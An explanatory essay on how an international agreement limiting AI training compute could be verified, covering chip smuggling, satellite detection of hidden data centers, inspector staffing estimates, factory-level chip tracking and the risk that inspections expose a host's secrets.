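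Large servers are easy to spot at a monitored gate, but their size does little to prevent smuggling along unmonitored routes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He had earlier insisted that the largest servers were too big to smuggle. In August, however, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers to China. The suspects had allegedly declared Japan as the destination, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* cites a report that they used forklifts and shipping containers.

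All this smuggling broke American export rules, which the Chinese government never agreed to enforce. Under a treaty, China would have to declare the chips, and it could probably find many of them, since selling them is legal there. But American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, and 390 H100-equivalents could reach the draft treaty's limit.

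### Why Scher and Thiergart would start at the factory

An inspecting party could look for hidden data centers instead of tracking chips. Whether this would work depends on how much computing an agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that cap training at fixed limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows what a violator would need to reach each limit in 30 days, assuming the same speed and power per H100 as before.

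| Limit on training | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 390 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,900 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 390,000 | 470 MW |

Satellites could probably find only the largest of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, mostly because smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Nobody had tried to hide the data centers in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state trying to conceal a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

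Scher and Thiergart add that a violator would not need a single large site. Developers are learning to train one model across several data centers, and a state could accept lower efficiency in return for secrecy. It could divide 390,000 H100s among 78 buildings of 5,000 each. Each building would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and could be hidden among the roughly 500 data centers that are larger.

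Searching would also take inspectors to many sites that have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, AI accounted for less than 20 percent of the electricity data centers used, and some of the data centers that don't run AI run governments' classified networks. But the chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point to other bottlenecks: only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors who follow each chip from the factory can notice when one fails to arrive, even if it was diverted to a very small site.

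These are good reasons to begin at the factory, but they apply only to new chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that finding existing chips would take declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would also search for data centers, and think this might find sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. If a chip factory is in the host's territory, the inspecting party needs a portal there too.

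### How many inspectors it would take

Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. The table multiplies these counts by three levels of staffing. Thirty people was the limit at Votkinsk. Ten people can keep a pair of inspectors at one door around the clock, with allowance for leave. Three can cover the door for one shift a day, if the host locks it and cameras watch it the rest of the time.

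| Sites covered | Number of sites | 30 people each | 10 people each | 3 people each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 10,000–40,000 | 3,400–13,000 | 1,000–4,000 |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 300,000–900,000 | 100,000–300,000 | 30,000–90,000 |
| All AI chips, gathered at 100,000 per site | About 200 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 600 |

The first two rows could be too high or too low. They include data centers without AI chips, which are probably the great majority. But the 2023 estimate probably missed some corporate and Chinese sites, and companies have built many more since.

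Remote sensors reduce the number of people needed from ten to three. They can monitor a locked door overnight, but they can't open a box, so someone still has to be there for deliveries. Someone also has to respond to alarms. If each of 1,325 sites had one unexplained alarm a month, inspectors would have to make about 16,000 visits a year, more than five times the IAEA's total for civil nuclear sites.

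A shared inspectorate would help if many countries joined. If five governments each wanted ten of their own inspectors at a site, they would send 50, while a common body could send ten. An agreement between only the United States and China would save few inspectors, because each country would be watching the other's sites anyway. Shared inspection may also be less rigorous. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START, New START and INF, all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest, at 54 to 59. Agreements among many countries generally scored lower, though the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had several parties and relied on IAEA inspectors, came close at 49. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted each feature, and they measure what the rules allow, which may differ from what inspectors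 would catch.

Gathering the chips in fewer places would do the most to reduce the number of people needed. Two hundred sites could hold all 20.2 million chips, with about 100,000 at each. Governments could bring the chips there by buying them, as Scher and colleagues propose, or by offering tax incentives to universities and small companies that move theirs, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

The saving would not last if the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year and the sites stayed the same size, because there would be more than 1,200 sites in two years. Moving millions of chips would also give smugglers an opportunity. And a government might hesitate to put most of its computing power in a few buildings whose locations a rival knows. Koopmanschap and Barten count the ability to cut power to a whole site from one point as an advantage, but an enemy could exploit this too.

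### What the inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of fear is why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal the rival's vulnerabilities. The two can make a deal only if some level of access would expose cheating and still be safe for the inspected side. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*, explaining that the problem is worst when a state cannot see enough from outside and when permitted and banned work share a building. Votkinsk had both difficulties, and so would an AI data center, where the same accelerators may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers.

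An X-ray of a standard Nvidia server at the dock would show a rival little that it could not learn by buying one. But an image of an unreleased server, or one built around a company's own chips, could show how many processors it held and how they were connected. Custom chips are common. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026.

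Delivery volumes are more sensitive. They would show when a hall was filling up, and so roughly when its owner could begin a large training run. The repair log would show how often the hardware failed. Daley warns that data of this kind could reveal how reliable a country's computing is and how quickly it could be mobilized. Outsiders already know part of this from Epoch AI, which estimates countries' shares of AI hardware from customs records. Those estimates cover whole countries, while a dock log would cover one building day by day.

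Resident inspectors would learn things that never entered the log, such as which contractors came and when the staff worked late. They could try to recruit employees. They would also see where the power lines and cooling equipment were, which would matter in a war. This last risk is the closest to the one Coe and Vaynman describe. A portal reduces it less for a data center than for a missile plant, because much of the equipment that keeps a data center running is outside the building.

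Daley thinks better technology could make the conflict worse. Software that is better at detecting cheating is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones collected years earlier. A host that fears this will hand over less. The inspecting party is then less sure of what it sees and asks for more access. Daley does not measure the strength of this effect, and his main example is the monitoring of training runs, which would expose far more than counting hardware at a door.

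The usual reply is that inspectors can collect only the information they need. Daley calls this "filterability" and adds that the host must be able to check what they collected. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network device designed to do both. It sends the inspectors only hashes, short codes computed from the data that do not disclose its contents, and an optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent. Inspectors at a dock could follow the same principle by keeping the detailed log in an on-site safe under both sides' seals and sending home only the difference between the expected and actual counts. That would keep delivery volumes out of the reports, but not from the inspectors themselves, who would still have seen the trucks.

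The CargoScan settlement is good evidence that rivals can agree on a limited measurement. It restricted what the X-ray could show, let the Soviet side check those limits, and lasted for 11 years after the dispute of March 1990. But the two sides had to agree on only one missile stage, whose length did not change. Server makers often release new models, and each might need new negotiations over what to hide. CargoScan also protected only the missile's design, while Washington received the number produced every month. At a data center, one of the secrets is the number of accelerators, which is what the inspectors are there to find out.

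Governments may avoid the conflict by exempting the places they care about most. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. An AI agreement could leave out military data centers in the same way. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because that could make verification much harder. If an agreement exempted such facilities, a host could lawfully send accelerators from a monitored dock to a building that no inspector could enter, and the log would still be accurate.
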